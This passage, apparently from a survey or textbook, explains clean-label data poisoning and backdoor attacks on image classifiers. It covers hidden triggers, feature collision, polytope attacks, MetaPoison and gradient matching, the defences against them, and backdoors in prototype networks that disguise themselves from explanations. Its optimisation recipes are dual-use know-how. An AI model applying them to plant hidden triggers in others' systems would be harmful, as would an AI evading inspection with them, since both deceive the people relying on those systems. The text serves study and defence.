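Poison Frogs causes an error on one image that the attacker chooses in advance. A *backdoor attack* targets every image that carries a *trigger*, such as a small coloured patch, which the attacker adds at test time. In BadNets, an attack from 2017, the attacker pastes the patch onto training images and gives them the wrong label. Someone inspecting the data could notice either change. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) uses feature collisions to avoid both visible patches and wrong labels in the training data.

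One of their pairs of classes was coffeepots and Scottish deerhounds. To make a network call any coffeepot with the patch a deerhound, the attacker starts from a photograph of a deerhound, b, and a photograph of a coffeepot with the patch pasted on, s, and solves

minimise ‖f(x) − f(s)‖₂² subject to ‖x − b‖∞ < 16/255

The poison looks like a deerhound, is labeled "deerhound" and contains no patch, but its features are those of a coffeepot with the patch. The training set also contains ordinary coffeepots with the right label. To fit both, the classifier has to treat whatever the patch adds to the features as a sign of a deerhound. The victim doesn't see the patch until the attacker uses it.

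One such poison might work only for one coffeepot with the patch in one place, so the full method makes many poisons together. At each step, it draws a new batch of coffeepots, pastes the patch on each at a random position, pairs each patched image with a poison that has similar features, and moves the poison's features closer to those of the patched image. Over thousands of steps, the poisons spread through the region of feature space that patched coffeepots occupy.

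Saha and colleagues matched the penultimate features of AlexNet and retrained only its last layer to distinguish two classes. In the ImageNet tests, they added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the class they wanted the network to choose. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture. The table gives accuracy on new images with the patch, averaged over ten pairs of classes, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

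| Classes | Clean classifier | Poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet pairs | 98.7% | 43.7% |
| Hand-picked ImageNet pairs | 99.7% | 42.8% |
| Pairs of dog breeds | 94.7% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 99.3% | 18.2% |

On random ImageNet pairs without the patch, the poisoned classifier was still 98.2% accurate. The CIFAR-10 attack had the advantage of using 800 poisons with only 1,500 clean images per class, and it always put the patch in the same corner.

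Hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack. With 100 poisons, accuracy on patched images was 43.7% for the hidden trigger and 42.4% for BadNets, and with 400 it was 21.4% and 22.3%. Halving the pixel limit to 8/255 also made little difference, raising accuracy only to 46.0%. Patch size mattered more. Accuracy was 63.0% with a patch half as wide and 11.8% with one twice as wide, although a large patch may also cover the object.

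The attack was weaker with more classes. With 20 classes, patched images from one chosen class received the intended label 69.3% of the time. When the patch had to work on images from any class, the rate was 30.7%, compared with 5% for random guessing. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes and one chosen source class, the rate was 36% with 400 poisons and 63.4% with 1,000 poisons.

Saha and colleagues also tried retraining more of the network. They matched features at the last convolutional layer and then trained all three layers above it from scratch. Accuracy on patched images was 64.6%, compared with 50.4% when they retrained only the final layer. The convolutional layers stayed frozen, so this was still not end-to-end training, and the collision survived at the layer where the attack had made it. But the match isn't exact, and three trainable layers have more ways to enlarge the remaining difference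 than one does. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack doesn't work at all on networks trained entirely from scratch, and presents a different hidden-trigger attack designed for them.

### Retests under other conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated each attack 100 times with random classes and images, then changed one condition at a time. For feature collision, they used 50 poisons with the faint copy and trained every layer of the small AlexNet. For the hidden trigger, they used 800 poisons and trained only the last layer of another small AlexNet. Both original set-ups use CIFAR-10.

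| Condition | Feature collision | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 69% |
| Usual optimiser, with randomly flipped and cropped images | 51% | 11% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7% | 59% |
| ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet | 4% | 18% |
| Feature extractor trained on a different dataset | 16% | 25% |
| Mirror image of the target at test time | 7% | not tested |

The 92% is well above the rates Shafahi and colleagues reported. The cause isn't clear, but the retest used twice as many training passes and larger steps.

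The pixel limit of 8/255 almost eliminated the feature collision attack but barely affected the hidden trigger attack, which fits how the two attacks work. When every layer is trained, feature collision needs the faint copy of the target, and the limit mostly rules that out. The hidden trigger attack is used against a frozen extractor, so tiny pixel changes are enough to give the poison its intended features, and training the classifier can't change them afterwards.

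The mirror-image result suggests a limit on what an attacker could do in the physical world. A poison made for one photograph of a car may fail on the next photograph of the same car, because a new angle or different light changes the picture more than flipping it does.

The original AlexNet tests also used an unusual form of transfer learning, because the victim retrained on the same dataset that had produced the feature extractor. For a fairer test, Schwarzschild and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new classifier on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, including 25 poisons with changes of at most 8/255. Feature collision then succeeded 22% of the time and the hidden-trigger attack 10%. When they trained the whole network from random weights with 500 poisons, the rates were 1.3% and 2.7%.

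The 22% is far below the 100% for InceptionV3, although the extractor was frozen in both tests. One likely reason is that ResNet-18 has only 512 penultimate features, so a classifier trained on 2,500 images may be unable to fit every poison. The images were also much smaller, and the Toronto attack had trouble with small images too. More poisons can make up for these disadvantages. The rate rose to 59% with 100 poisons and 93% with 250, the number of images in each class.

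More recent tests confirm that feature collision is unreliable with this network. Han and colleagues put 500 poisons into CIFAR-10 and trained a classifier on a frozen ResNet-18. The attack succeeded in 15% of trials with a pixel limit of 8/255, 25% with 16/255 and 35% with 22/255. Each rate comes from only 20 trials.

Success rates vary much more between targets than these averages show. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained clean classifiers 100 times and recorded how confidently they recognised each test image throughout training. They used these records to select the easiest and hardest images to learn as targets, keeping only those that every clean classifier eventually got right. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the easiest images and 28.4% of the hardest. This agrees with the 2018 finding that unusual aeroplanes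 make better targets. An attacker who can choose the target therefore has much better odds than an average suggests.

The effect of feature-space poisons also wears off gradually if the victim later retrains the network end to end on clean data, according to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). Systems that keep an encoder frozen are still exposed. Many of the reward models that score an image generator's pictures during training rely on a frozen public encoder such as CLIP, and in *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) used feature collisions to corrupt these models.

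## Poisoning a network the attacker has not seen, and finding the poisons

Poison Frogs depends on the attacker having the victim's exact feature extractor. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision succeeded 22% of the time when the attacker and the victim used the same frozen ResNet-18. In *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues tried the same poisoned images on a ResNet-18 with different weights, and the success rate fell to 6%.

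### Why collisions don't carry over

The attacker's pixel changes exploit details of one network's filters. In another network, even one of the same design, they move the poisoned frog's features less or in a different direction, so the features stay near those of other frogs. Two networks of the same design give the same photograph different features because training starts from random weights, but this difference alone needn't stop the attacker. A collision would survive if one network's features were just a rotated copy of the other's.

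The attacker can make poisons that collide with the target in several networks at once and hope that the victim's network behaves like them. But each network adds hundreds or thousands of feature values for every poison to match. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that the optimiser then tends to add visible parts of the target to the poisons. When they altered pictures of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, the fish's tail appeared in one poison and nearly the whole fish in another.

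A poison can fail even when its features land close to the target's. In the two-feature example from Poison Frogs, the poison lay just beyond the target, so a classifier could fit the poison and still classify the target correctly.

### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that each poison match the target. Their attack, Convex Polytope, places several poisons around the target in feature space. The target t should be a weighted average of the poisons x₁, …, xₖ:

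f(t) = Σⱼ cⱼ f(xⱼ), where every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ cⱼ = 1

The set of all such averages is the poisons' *convex hull*. For two poisons it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle.

Suppose a linear classifier gives every poison the label "frog". For any other class, the gap between the two scores at a point z in feature space is

g(z) = (w_frog − w_other) · z + b_frog − b_other

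and this gap is positive at every poison. Because the weights cⱼ add up to 1, the gap at the target is the same weighted average of the gaps at the poisons:

g(f(t)) = Σⱼ cⱼ g(f(xⱼ)) > 0

An average of positive numbers is positive, so the classifier must also label the target "frog". But if the target lies outside the hull, a flat boundary can separate it from the poisons, so some linear classifier labels all the poisons "frog" and the target something else.

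The poisons' features can be some distance from the target's. If the target's features are (2, 1), it lies between poisons at (1, 1) and (3, 1) just as it lies between poisons at (1.99, 1) and (2.01, 1). If the target's features are (2.5, 1) in the victim's network and the poisons' features are unchanged, the target is still between the first pair.

The guarantee requires that the victim's classifier fit all the poisons and that the target be inside their hull in the victim's feature space. The target will almost never be exactly inside the hull in an unseen network, because five poisons span at most four dimensions, while ResNet-18 has 512 penultimate features. The attacker can only hope that the target ends up near the hull. That is still an improvement on a collision, because the hull contains the poisons, so the target is never further from the hull than from the nearest poison.

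To make the poisons, the attacker trains m substitute networks f₁, …, fₘ and solves

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖₂² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖₂² subject to ‖xⱼ − bⱼ‖∞ ≤ ε

where bⱼ is the unaltered image behind poison j. The weights cᵢⱼ can differ between networks, so the target may lie in a different part of the hull in each. Every round of the search finds the best weights for the current poisons, takes one gradient step on the pixels, and clips any change larger than ε. The substitute networks also use dropout, which switches off random units at each step, so that the poisons have to work on many slightly different networks.

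In the main test, the attacker tried to get a CIFAR-10 frog classified as a ship. The victim had a frozen feature extractor and trained a new classifier on 500 images, five of them poisoned ships with pixel changes of up to 0.1, or about 25 out of 255. The attacker used 18 substitute networks of six designs, and the victims were new networks of those six designs and two others. Over 50 target frogs, feature collision with the same substitutes never had a success rate above 50% on any victim, whereas Convex Polytope's was close to 50% or higher on most of them.

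These conditions favor the attacker, because the substitutes were trained on the same 48,000 images as the victim's extractor, and the victim trained long enough to overfit the 500 images. When the substitutes and the victim shared no training images, Aghakhani and colleagues measured success rates of only 20% to 25%.

Surrounding the target in the penultimate layer almost never worked if the victim trained every layer. Zhu and colleagues then applied the same objective at several depths of each substitute, and the success rate rose above 60% on victims with the same architectures as the substitutes. GoogLeNet, which has a quite different architecture, was still very hard to poison.

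### Centring the target

Convex Polytope has no reason to improve the poisons further once the target is just inside the hull. The target therefore tends to lie near the edge, where a small difference between networks can push it out. Bullseye Polytope fixes all the weights at 1/k, which puts the target at the average of the poisons:

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖₂² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖₂²

This also removes the slowest part of the search. With 18 substitutes and five poisons, 4,000 steps took 47 minutes instead of 1,002.

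Aghakhani and colleagues reused the earlier test with frogs and ships. With a frozen extractor, the version of Bullseye Polytope that averages three random dropout settings beat Convex Polytope by about 7 percentage points over the course of the search. With end-to-end training, the gain was 27 points. To check that the gain came from centring and not just from fixing the weights, they tried nine sets of unequal fixed weights. The attack generally worked better with more even weights, particularly on network designs the attacker hadn't used.

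Larger pixel changes helped only up to a point. In shorter runs of 800 steps, success was 4.5% with a limit of 0.01, 40.4% with 0.05 and 43.3% with 0.3. Adding poisons helped more, with success at 28% for three poisons, 42.5% for five and 57.8% for ten. Most failures happened when the victim's training set contained ordinary frogs very close to the target. Those frogs often led the classifier to label some of the poisons as frogs too. With five poisons, the retrained classifiers labelled only 84% of the poisons as ships, so the condition that the classifier fit them all often failed.

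Averaging can also help with a practical weakness of feature collision, which usually fails on a mirror image of its target. The attacker replaces f(t) with the average features of several photographs of the same object. Using pictures of cars on a turntable, Aghakhani and colleagues aimed five poisons at five views of a car and succeeded on 49.6% of the views they hadn't used, over 16 percentage points more than with a single view. They excluded six of the 20 cars because the networks didn't recognise them reliably enough to begin with.

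### Steering the training

Collisions and hulls are indirect methods. What the attacker wants is for a network trained on the poisoned data to mislabel the target:

minimise over the poisons: L(t, y′; θ*) where θ* = the weights that training on the poisoned data produces

Here y′ is the label the attacker wants. Solving this exactly would mean differentiating through an entire training run for every change to the pixels. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, look only two training steps ahead:

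θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁)

The attacker then adjusts the poisons' pixels to lower L(t, y′; θ₂). Poisons made for one network at one stage of training would suit only that stage, so the method averages over 24 networks at different stages and regularly restarts them from new random weights.

Under the conditions Poison Frogs used for retraining every layer, MetaPoison succeeded 100% of the time with about 25 poisons out of 50,000 images, without blending in a faint copy of the target. On networks trained from random weights, with 1% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the classes and the network design, while poisons made by feature collision succeeded 0% of the time. Poisons made on a ResNet-20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other network designs. MetaPoison also succeeded more than 15% of the time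 on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network and training method, with 0.5% of the images poisoned.

Huang and colleagues plotted the features for one successful attack with five poisons. The poisons weren't near the target, or even among the images of the target's class, but retraining still moved the target across the boundary. The plot covers only two directions in feature space, so it can't rule out every kind of closeness, but the method doesn't require the poisons to be close to the target.

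The poisons also don't have to come from the class the attacker wants the network to choose. In one experiment, poisoned images of birds stopped networks from recognising a particular bird, with a success rate of 100%. The attacker altered 10% of the training set, which in CIFAR-10 is every image of a bird.

Looking ahead is expensive. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, put the cost of MetaPoison at roughly 8,900 passes through the training data. Their own method, *gradient matching*, needs one trained network and about as much computation as a single pass. If the target were in the training set with the label y′, each training step would push the weights towards that label. Correctly labelled poisons can imitate the push. The attack minimises

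1 − cos( ∇L(t, y′; θ), Σⱼ ∇L(xⱼ, yⱼ; θ) )

where the gradients are with respect to the network's weights, in all layers. A training step of size α on the poisons changes the loss on the mislabelled target by approximately

−α ∇L(t, y′; θ) · Σⱼ ∇L(xⱼ, yⱼ; θ)

so if the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the poisons teaches the network the wrong label for the target. The ordinary images contribute gradients as well, and the attack checks the match only at one set of trained weights, so the formula doesn't guarantee success over a whole training run.

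Matching gradients is a looser requirement than a feature collision, as the last layer illustrates. For the weights of the poisons' class, an image x contributes a gradient of −(1 − p(x)) f(x), where p(x) is the probability that the network gives that class. For those weights, a match means that a weighted sum of the poisons' features points in the same direction as the target's features, so no single poison has to be near the target.

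With this method, Geiping and colleagues poisoned a ResNet-34 trained from scratch on the full ImageNet collection. They altered 0.1% of the images, by at most 8/255. In their example, altered pictures of labradors made the network misclassify an otter.

### How much depends on the test

Each team measured the rates reported so far using tests it designed for its own attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues, who found feature collision and the hidden trigger fragile when they retested them, also retested the two attacks in the next table. The clean-label backdoor, from 2018, makes an image harder to recognise and adds a small patch, so that the network learns to rely on the patch.

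| Condition | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 88% | 86% |
| Usual optimiser, with randomly flipped and cropped images | 12% | 1% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 80% | 10% |
| Feature extractor trained on a different dataset | 100% | 2% |
| A network design the attacker didn't use | 16% | 86% |
| Mirror image of the target at test time | 40% | not tested |

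(The paper's text gives 19%, but its table gives 12%.) Combining the usual optimiser with random flips and crops, as most people do when training image classifiers, weakened both attacks the most. With flips and crops but its original optimiser, Convex Polytope still succeeded 37% of the time. The backdoor's 86% on another design doesn't show that it is unusually strong, because its original set-up already used different designs for the attacker and the victim.

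The benchmark gives good reason not to compare attacks by the percentage of training data they poison, although researchers usually state an attacker's budget that way. Which attack does better at a given percentage depends on the size of the dataset. With poisons fixed at 1% of the data, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% with five poisons among 500 images to 26% with 500 among 50,000, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%.

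To compare the attacks fairly, the researchers gave every attack one network to work with and a limit of 8/255. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: same frozen network | CIFAR-10: other frozen networks | CIFAR-10: trained from scratch | TinyImageNet: same frozen network | TinyImageNet: other frozen networks | TinyImageNet: trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
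| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Centring the target makes a big difference when the attacker has the victim's extractor but hardly any otherwise. Aghakhani and colleagues found that Bullseye Polytope's success rate dropped from 85% to 10% on a ResNet-18 with different weights. Their own, much higher rates on unseen networks came from using 12 or 18 substitutes, so the variety of substitutes seems to matter at least as much as the shape of the hull. Another benchmark result fits this. When the attacker used several networks to make 250 poisons, plain feature collision succeeded 69% of the time in the black-box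 test and Convex Polytope 37%.

Gradient matching was clearly the best attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, but its 26% success rate is an average of 45% on ResNet-18 (the design the attacker had), 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG-11. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope reached 44%, which is surprising because it was designed for transfer learning. Its lead over gradient matching may be chance, because these rates come from 25 trials each.

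An attacker might not be able to get enough poisons into the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted where the first 100 results came from. For each class, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. In a task with 1,000 classes, someone who controlled 10% of one class would control 0.01% of the data, much less than most of these experiments assume.

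### Asking the neighbours

If a poisoned image of a frog has the features of an aeroplane, most of its neighbours in feature space are labelled "aeroplane". *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this to clean the training set. For each training image, the defence finds the k images with the nearest penultimate-layer features, and removes the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. Papernot and McDaniel's defence, also called Deep k-NN, checks images at test time instead.

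The choice of k matters because poisons can be one another's nearest neighbours. Five poisoned frogs around the same aeroplane, for example, could outvote the aeroplanes when k = 3. Once k is more than twice the number of poisons, they can't form a majority. The defender doesn't know that number, but Peri and colleagues found that any k between one and two times the size of a class worked well. For classes with few images, they recommend copying the images until all classes are the same size.

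| Attack | k | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 50 poisons at a time | 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Convex Polytope, 5 poisons at a time | 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 0% |

The test included only poisons that had succeeded without a defence. A simpler method, which removes the images furthest from the centre of their class, found 509 of the Convex Polytope poisons but only 395 of the 800 feature-collision poisons. An adversarially trained feature extractor stopped 98.6% of the Convex Polytope attacks without removing any images, but reduced accuracy on ordinary images from about 94% to 85%.

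Bullseye Polytope was harder to filter out than Convex Polytope. With five poisons and k = 1, 20.5% of Bullseye Polytope attacks succeeded, compared with 6.8% for Convex Polytope. With ten poisons and k = 10, the figures were 26.5% and 2.3%. Larger values of k stopped both attacks. The vote also becomes unreliable if the poisons outnumber the real images of the target's class. It has the same problem if the target belongs to none of the classes in the training set, because the target has no cluster of correctly labelled neighbours to expose the poisons.

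The convex-hull argument gives the defender some help. Before the attack, a linear classifier on the same features correctly labels the target an aeroplane. If that classifier put every poison on the frog side, it would also put any target inside their hull there. So at least one poison must lie on the aeroplane side of the original boundary, where its neighbours are likely to have a different label, though the others can stay among the frogs.

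The same is not true of MetaPoison or gradient matching. Their poisons influence the weights during training, so all of them can keep features typical of their own class, in which case their labels will match those of their neighbours. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their defence relies on poisons gathering near the target. Huang and colleagues suggested that it might be less effective against MetaPoison, but didn't test this.

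### Starting from two known poisons

Han and colleagues tested Deep k-NN against gradient matching in 2026, along with their own defence, SAGE, which looks for images that resemble known poisons. The defender first has experts verify a few training images. For CIFAR-10 the default is 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. SAGE compares every other image x with these, using the cosine similarity sⱼ between their features, and computes

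score(x) = Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

where gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image. It removes x if the score is at least 0.5.

Clean examples outnumber the poisons by ten to one, so a small difference in similarity isn't enough. If x is equally similar to all 20 clean images and equally similar to both poisons, SAGE removes it only when the second similarity exceeds the first by ln(10)/τ. With τ at about 13, a value the researchers report for the extractor they used, that is 0.18. (Another table in the paper gives 3.5 for what seems to be the same setting, which would require a difference of 0.65.)

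The feature extractor is a ResNet-18 that the researchers trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to give images with the same label similar features. They didn't retrain it on the verified images, because 22 are too few to fit a classifier. It's not obvious that this should work, because the extractor learned to recognise objects and a poisoned ship still looks like a ship. SAGE can succeed only if the attacker's pixel changes produce a common pattern in the features of a network that the attacker never used.

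The table gives averages over 20 trials with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and pixel changes limited to 16/255. EPIC, a defence from 2022, groups training images by their gradients and drops isolated ones during training. It doesn't need any verified images.

| Attack, and its success without a defence | Defence | Attack success | Poisons found | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 25% | SAGE | 0% | 497 | 769 |
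| | Deep k-NN | 10% | 85 | 273 |
| | EPIC | 0% | 454 | 9,190 |
| Bullseye Polytope, 100% | SAGE | 0% | 496 | 832 |
| | Deep k-NN | 0% | 176 | 363 |
| | EPIC | 15% | 481 | 9,237 |
| Gradient matching, 95% | SAGE | 5% | 480 | 897 |
| | Deep k-NN | 10% | 39 | 225 |
| | EPIC | 5% | 60 | 20,174 |

With limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 22/255, SAGE kept attack success at or below 5% and found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. Against gradient matching, it removed fewer than 900 images at every limit, while EPIC removed more than 19,000. When EPIC removed 20,174 of the 50,000 images, it caught 60 poisons, whereas removing the same number at random would have caught about 200.

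Deep k-NN found far fewer poisons than in its original tests, and the fewest for gradient matching, as expected from the argument about neighbours. It found more as the pixel limit rose, perhaps because larger changes move the features further from the poison's own class. Its low score on feature collision is partly due to the weakness of the attack. Only a quarter of those attacks succeeded without a defence, so many of the poisons probably never got near their targets.

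The attack success rates for gradient matching call for more caution than the poison counts. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisons in place, yet attack success fell from 95% to 10%. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 90.1%, although the defense removed only 225 of the 50,000 images. SAGE's accuracy was similar, at 89.9%. Removing so little data is unlikely to lower accuracy by nearly five points. It seems more likely that the researchers trained the defended networks somewhat differently from the undefended ones, which could also have weakened the attack.

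On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons and reduced attack success from 30% to 10%, or from six successes to two in 20 trials. It removed 187 images and was the only defence in the test that didn't reduce accuracy. SAGE was less effective against the four backdoor attacks that Han and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, where success rates fell from between 90% and 94% to between 13% and 46%.

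SAGE's main drawback is that it needs a verified set of poisons and clean examples. Somebody has to find two poisons before the method can find the others, and professional annotators miss most poisons of this kind. The clean examples also have to cover every class. When the researchers picked them at random, SAGE removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, instead of about 200. They didn't test what happens if a poison is included among the clean examples by mistake.

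Han and colleagues also left the study of attacks designed to evade SAGE to future work. An attacker doesn't know which images the experts will verify, but could make the poisons less alike, so that two of them reveal little about the rest. Bullseye Polytope allows this because it constrains only the average of the poisons' features. Han and colleagues expect that each poison would then be less effective, but nobody has yet measured how much less effective the attack would be.

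## Explanations that rely on feature similarity: prototype networks

Deep k-NN detects poisoned images by examining their neighbours in feature space. Prototype networks use the same kind of comparison to explain their decisions. When such a network classifies a bird as a woodpecker, it shows patches of the photograph next to the patches of training photographs with the most similar features. The explanation helps only if the paired patches also look alike to people, and for the same reasons that their features are similar.

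### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), the design that most later prototype networks build on. The paper's main test used CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

The convolutional layers turn a 224-by-224 photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with its own feature vector. ProtoPNet also learns ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all, and each prototype p is a vector of the same length. For every prototype, the network finds the position whose features z are closest and turns the distance into a score:

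similarity = log( (‖z − p‖₂² + 1) / (‖z − p‖₂² + ε) )

The score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero, and the small constant ε keeps it finite. Ignoring ε, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a score of 2.4, and 0.0015 gives 6.5.

A linear layer then adds up the scores for each species. Similarity to a species' own prototypes raises its total, and training pushes the weights for other species' prototypes towards zero. One photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 for a prototype of its wing, and the network classified it correctly.

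During training, the loss pulls each photograph's closest patch towards a prototype of its own species and pushes its patches away from the prototypes of other species. The network then replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so every prototype corresponds to a real image patch. To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7-by-7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the top 5% of values. The explanation has the form "this looks like that". ProtoPNet's accuracy is at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design.

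The score measures only the distance between two feature vectors, and the training loss only rewards vectors that separate the species, regardless of how patches look to people. A high score therefore doesn't justify Chen and colleagues' inference that the patch contains "a similar concept" to the prototype. The picture beside a prototype is also only one of many inputs that could produce nearly the same features, and these inputs can look entirely different.

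### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches that are similar to ProtoPNet look similar to people, and the reverse. For the first test, they took a correctly classified photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, then used PGD to look for a pixel change δ that solves

maximise (average similarity at a new place) − (average similarity at the old place), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

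In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph. After the attack, the prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher score. The predicted species stayed correct in the examples, so someone who checked only the prediction would not have noticed the attack.

The researchers measured how often this works by attacking the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 photographs. They counted a success if at least one match moved. They also tried adversarial training as a remedy, using a fast version that takes a single gradient step per batch.

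| Network and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under a label attack | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training cut the success rate by more than half but lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The success rates somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because an attack counted as successful if it moved just one of five matches, even if the new location was reasonable.

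The rectangle can mislead even when it is in a sensible place. Each of the 49 grid positions covers 32 by 32 pixels, but its features depend on a much larger area of the image. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, therefore attacked only the pixels outside the rectangle. If the match score depended only on the pixels inside, it couldn't change. In one example the score fell by 75%, and in another the rectangle moved. Their remedy is to pass each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out, and to penalise any difference between the two maps of scores.

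### What compression does to the scores

In their second test, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEGs, which leaves faint artefacts. The same mismatch could arise by accident if a dataset combined pictures from two sources. They then trained ProtoPNets on the mixture and compared each test photograph's scores with and without compression.

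The explanations for compressed photographs looked reasonable, matching heads with heads. The uncompressed photographs looked almost the same, but the scores for the same prototypes dropped sharply and different prototypes often scored highest. As a remedy, the researchers compressed a random half of the training images, regardless of species.

| Network | Test images compressed as in training | Uncompressed test images | Compressed as before, after the remedy | Uncompressed, after the remedy |
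|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

Only half of the species differ between the first two columns, so accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The network had learned to use the artefacts to narrow the choice from 200 species to 100. A viewer who saw two matching heads would have had no reason to suspect this. The remedy restored accuracy and made the scores steadier, though not fully consistent.

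### Classifying birds with car prototypes

Accuracy doesn't show whether the prototypes make sense. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) demonstrated this in *Birds look like cars* with ProtoViT, a version of ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer. They trained the network to classify birds, replaced every prototype with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs, and trained it a little further. For comparison, they also trained networks that took their prototypes from car photographs in the usual replacement step.

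| Transformer | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes from the usual step | Car prototypes swapped in afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

The best network lost only 1.5 points. In one explanation, the strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet was a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4 between its eye and a car's headlight.

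Similarity to 2,000 fixed points in feature space can pin down an image's features well enough to classify it, even if the points come from cars, just as someone can work out where they are from their distances to any three landmarks. The result is therefore poor evidence that the original network confused birds with cars, but it does show that good accuracy doesn't guarantee meaningful prototypes. Using the swap as an attack requires full access to the network, and anyone who saw the whole car photographs would notice, though small patches could be harder to recognise.

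Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a prototype network that skips the replacement step and so isn't vulnerable to the same swap. The networks classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. The attacker controls training and makes the network reverse its prediction whenever a small patch appears in a corner. In the *disguising* version, the loss also keeps the features of an image with the patch close to those of the same image without it. In the *red herring* version, the explanation can change and provide false evidence for the new prediction.

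The patch changed 75% to 91% of predictions in the disguising attack and 78% to 97% in the red herring attack, across three network designs and both tasks. For the newest design, ConvNeXt, the disguising attack on skin lesions changed 91.0% of predictions and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 87.6% to 87.5%.

The disguise can't be perfect, because PIP-Net computes the class from the prototype scores alone, so an attack must change at least one score to change the class. In one successful attack, the patch activated a single new prototype that looked plausible and was enough to change the prediction. The explanation correctly displayed that prototype but didn't show that the patch in the corner had activated it. Baniecki and Biecek support this with sample pictures but didn't count how often the explanation hid the patch. In some failed attacks, the network highlighted the patch.

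A prototype network's explanations don't protect against attacks when nobody checks them, although one hope for these networks was that an attacker would have to fool the explanation as well as the classifier. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) found that a prototype network trained on images of ballots lost accuracy under black-box attacks, as ordinary networks did.

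### Whether people agree with the matches

The examples so far involve deliberate changes to the images, the training data or the network. Human studies show that people often disagree with the matches on ordinary photographs too.

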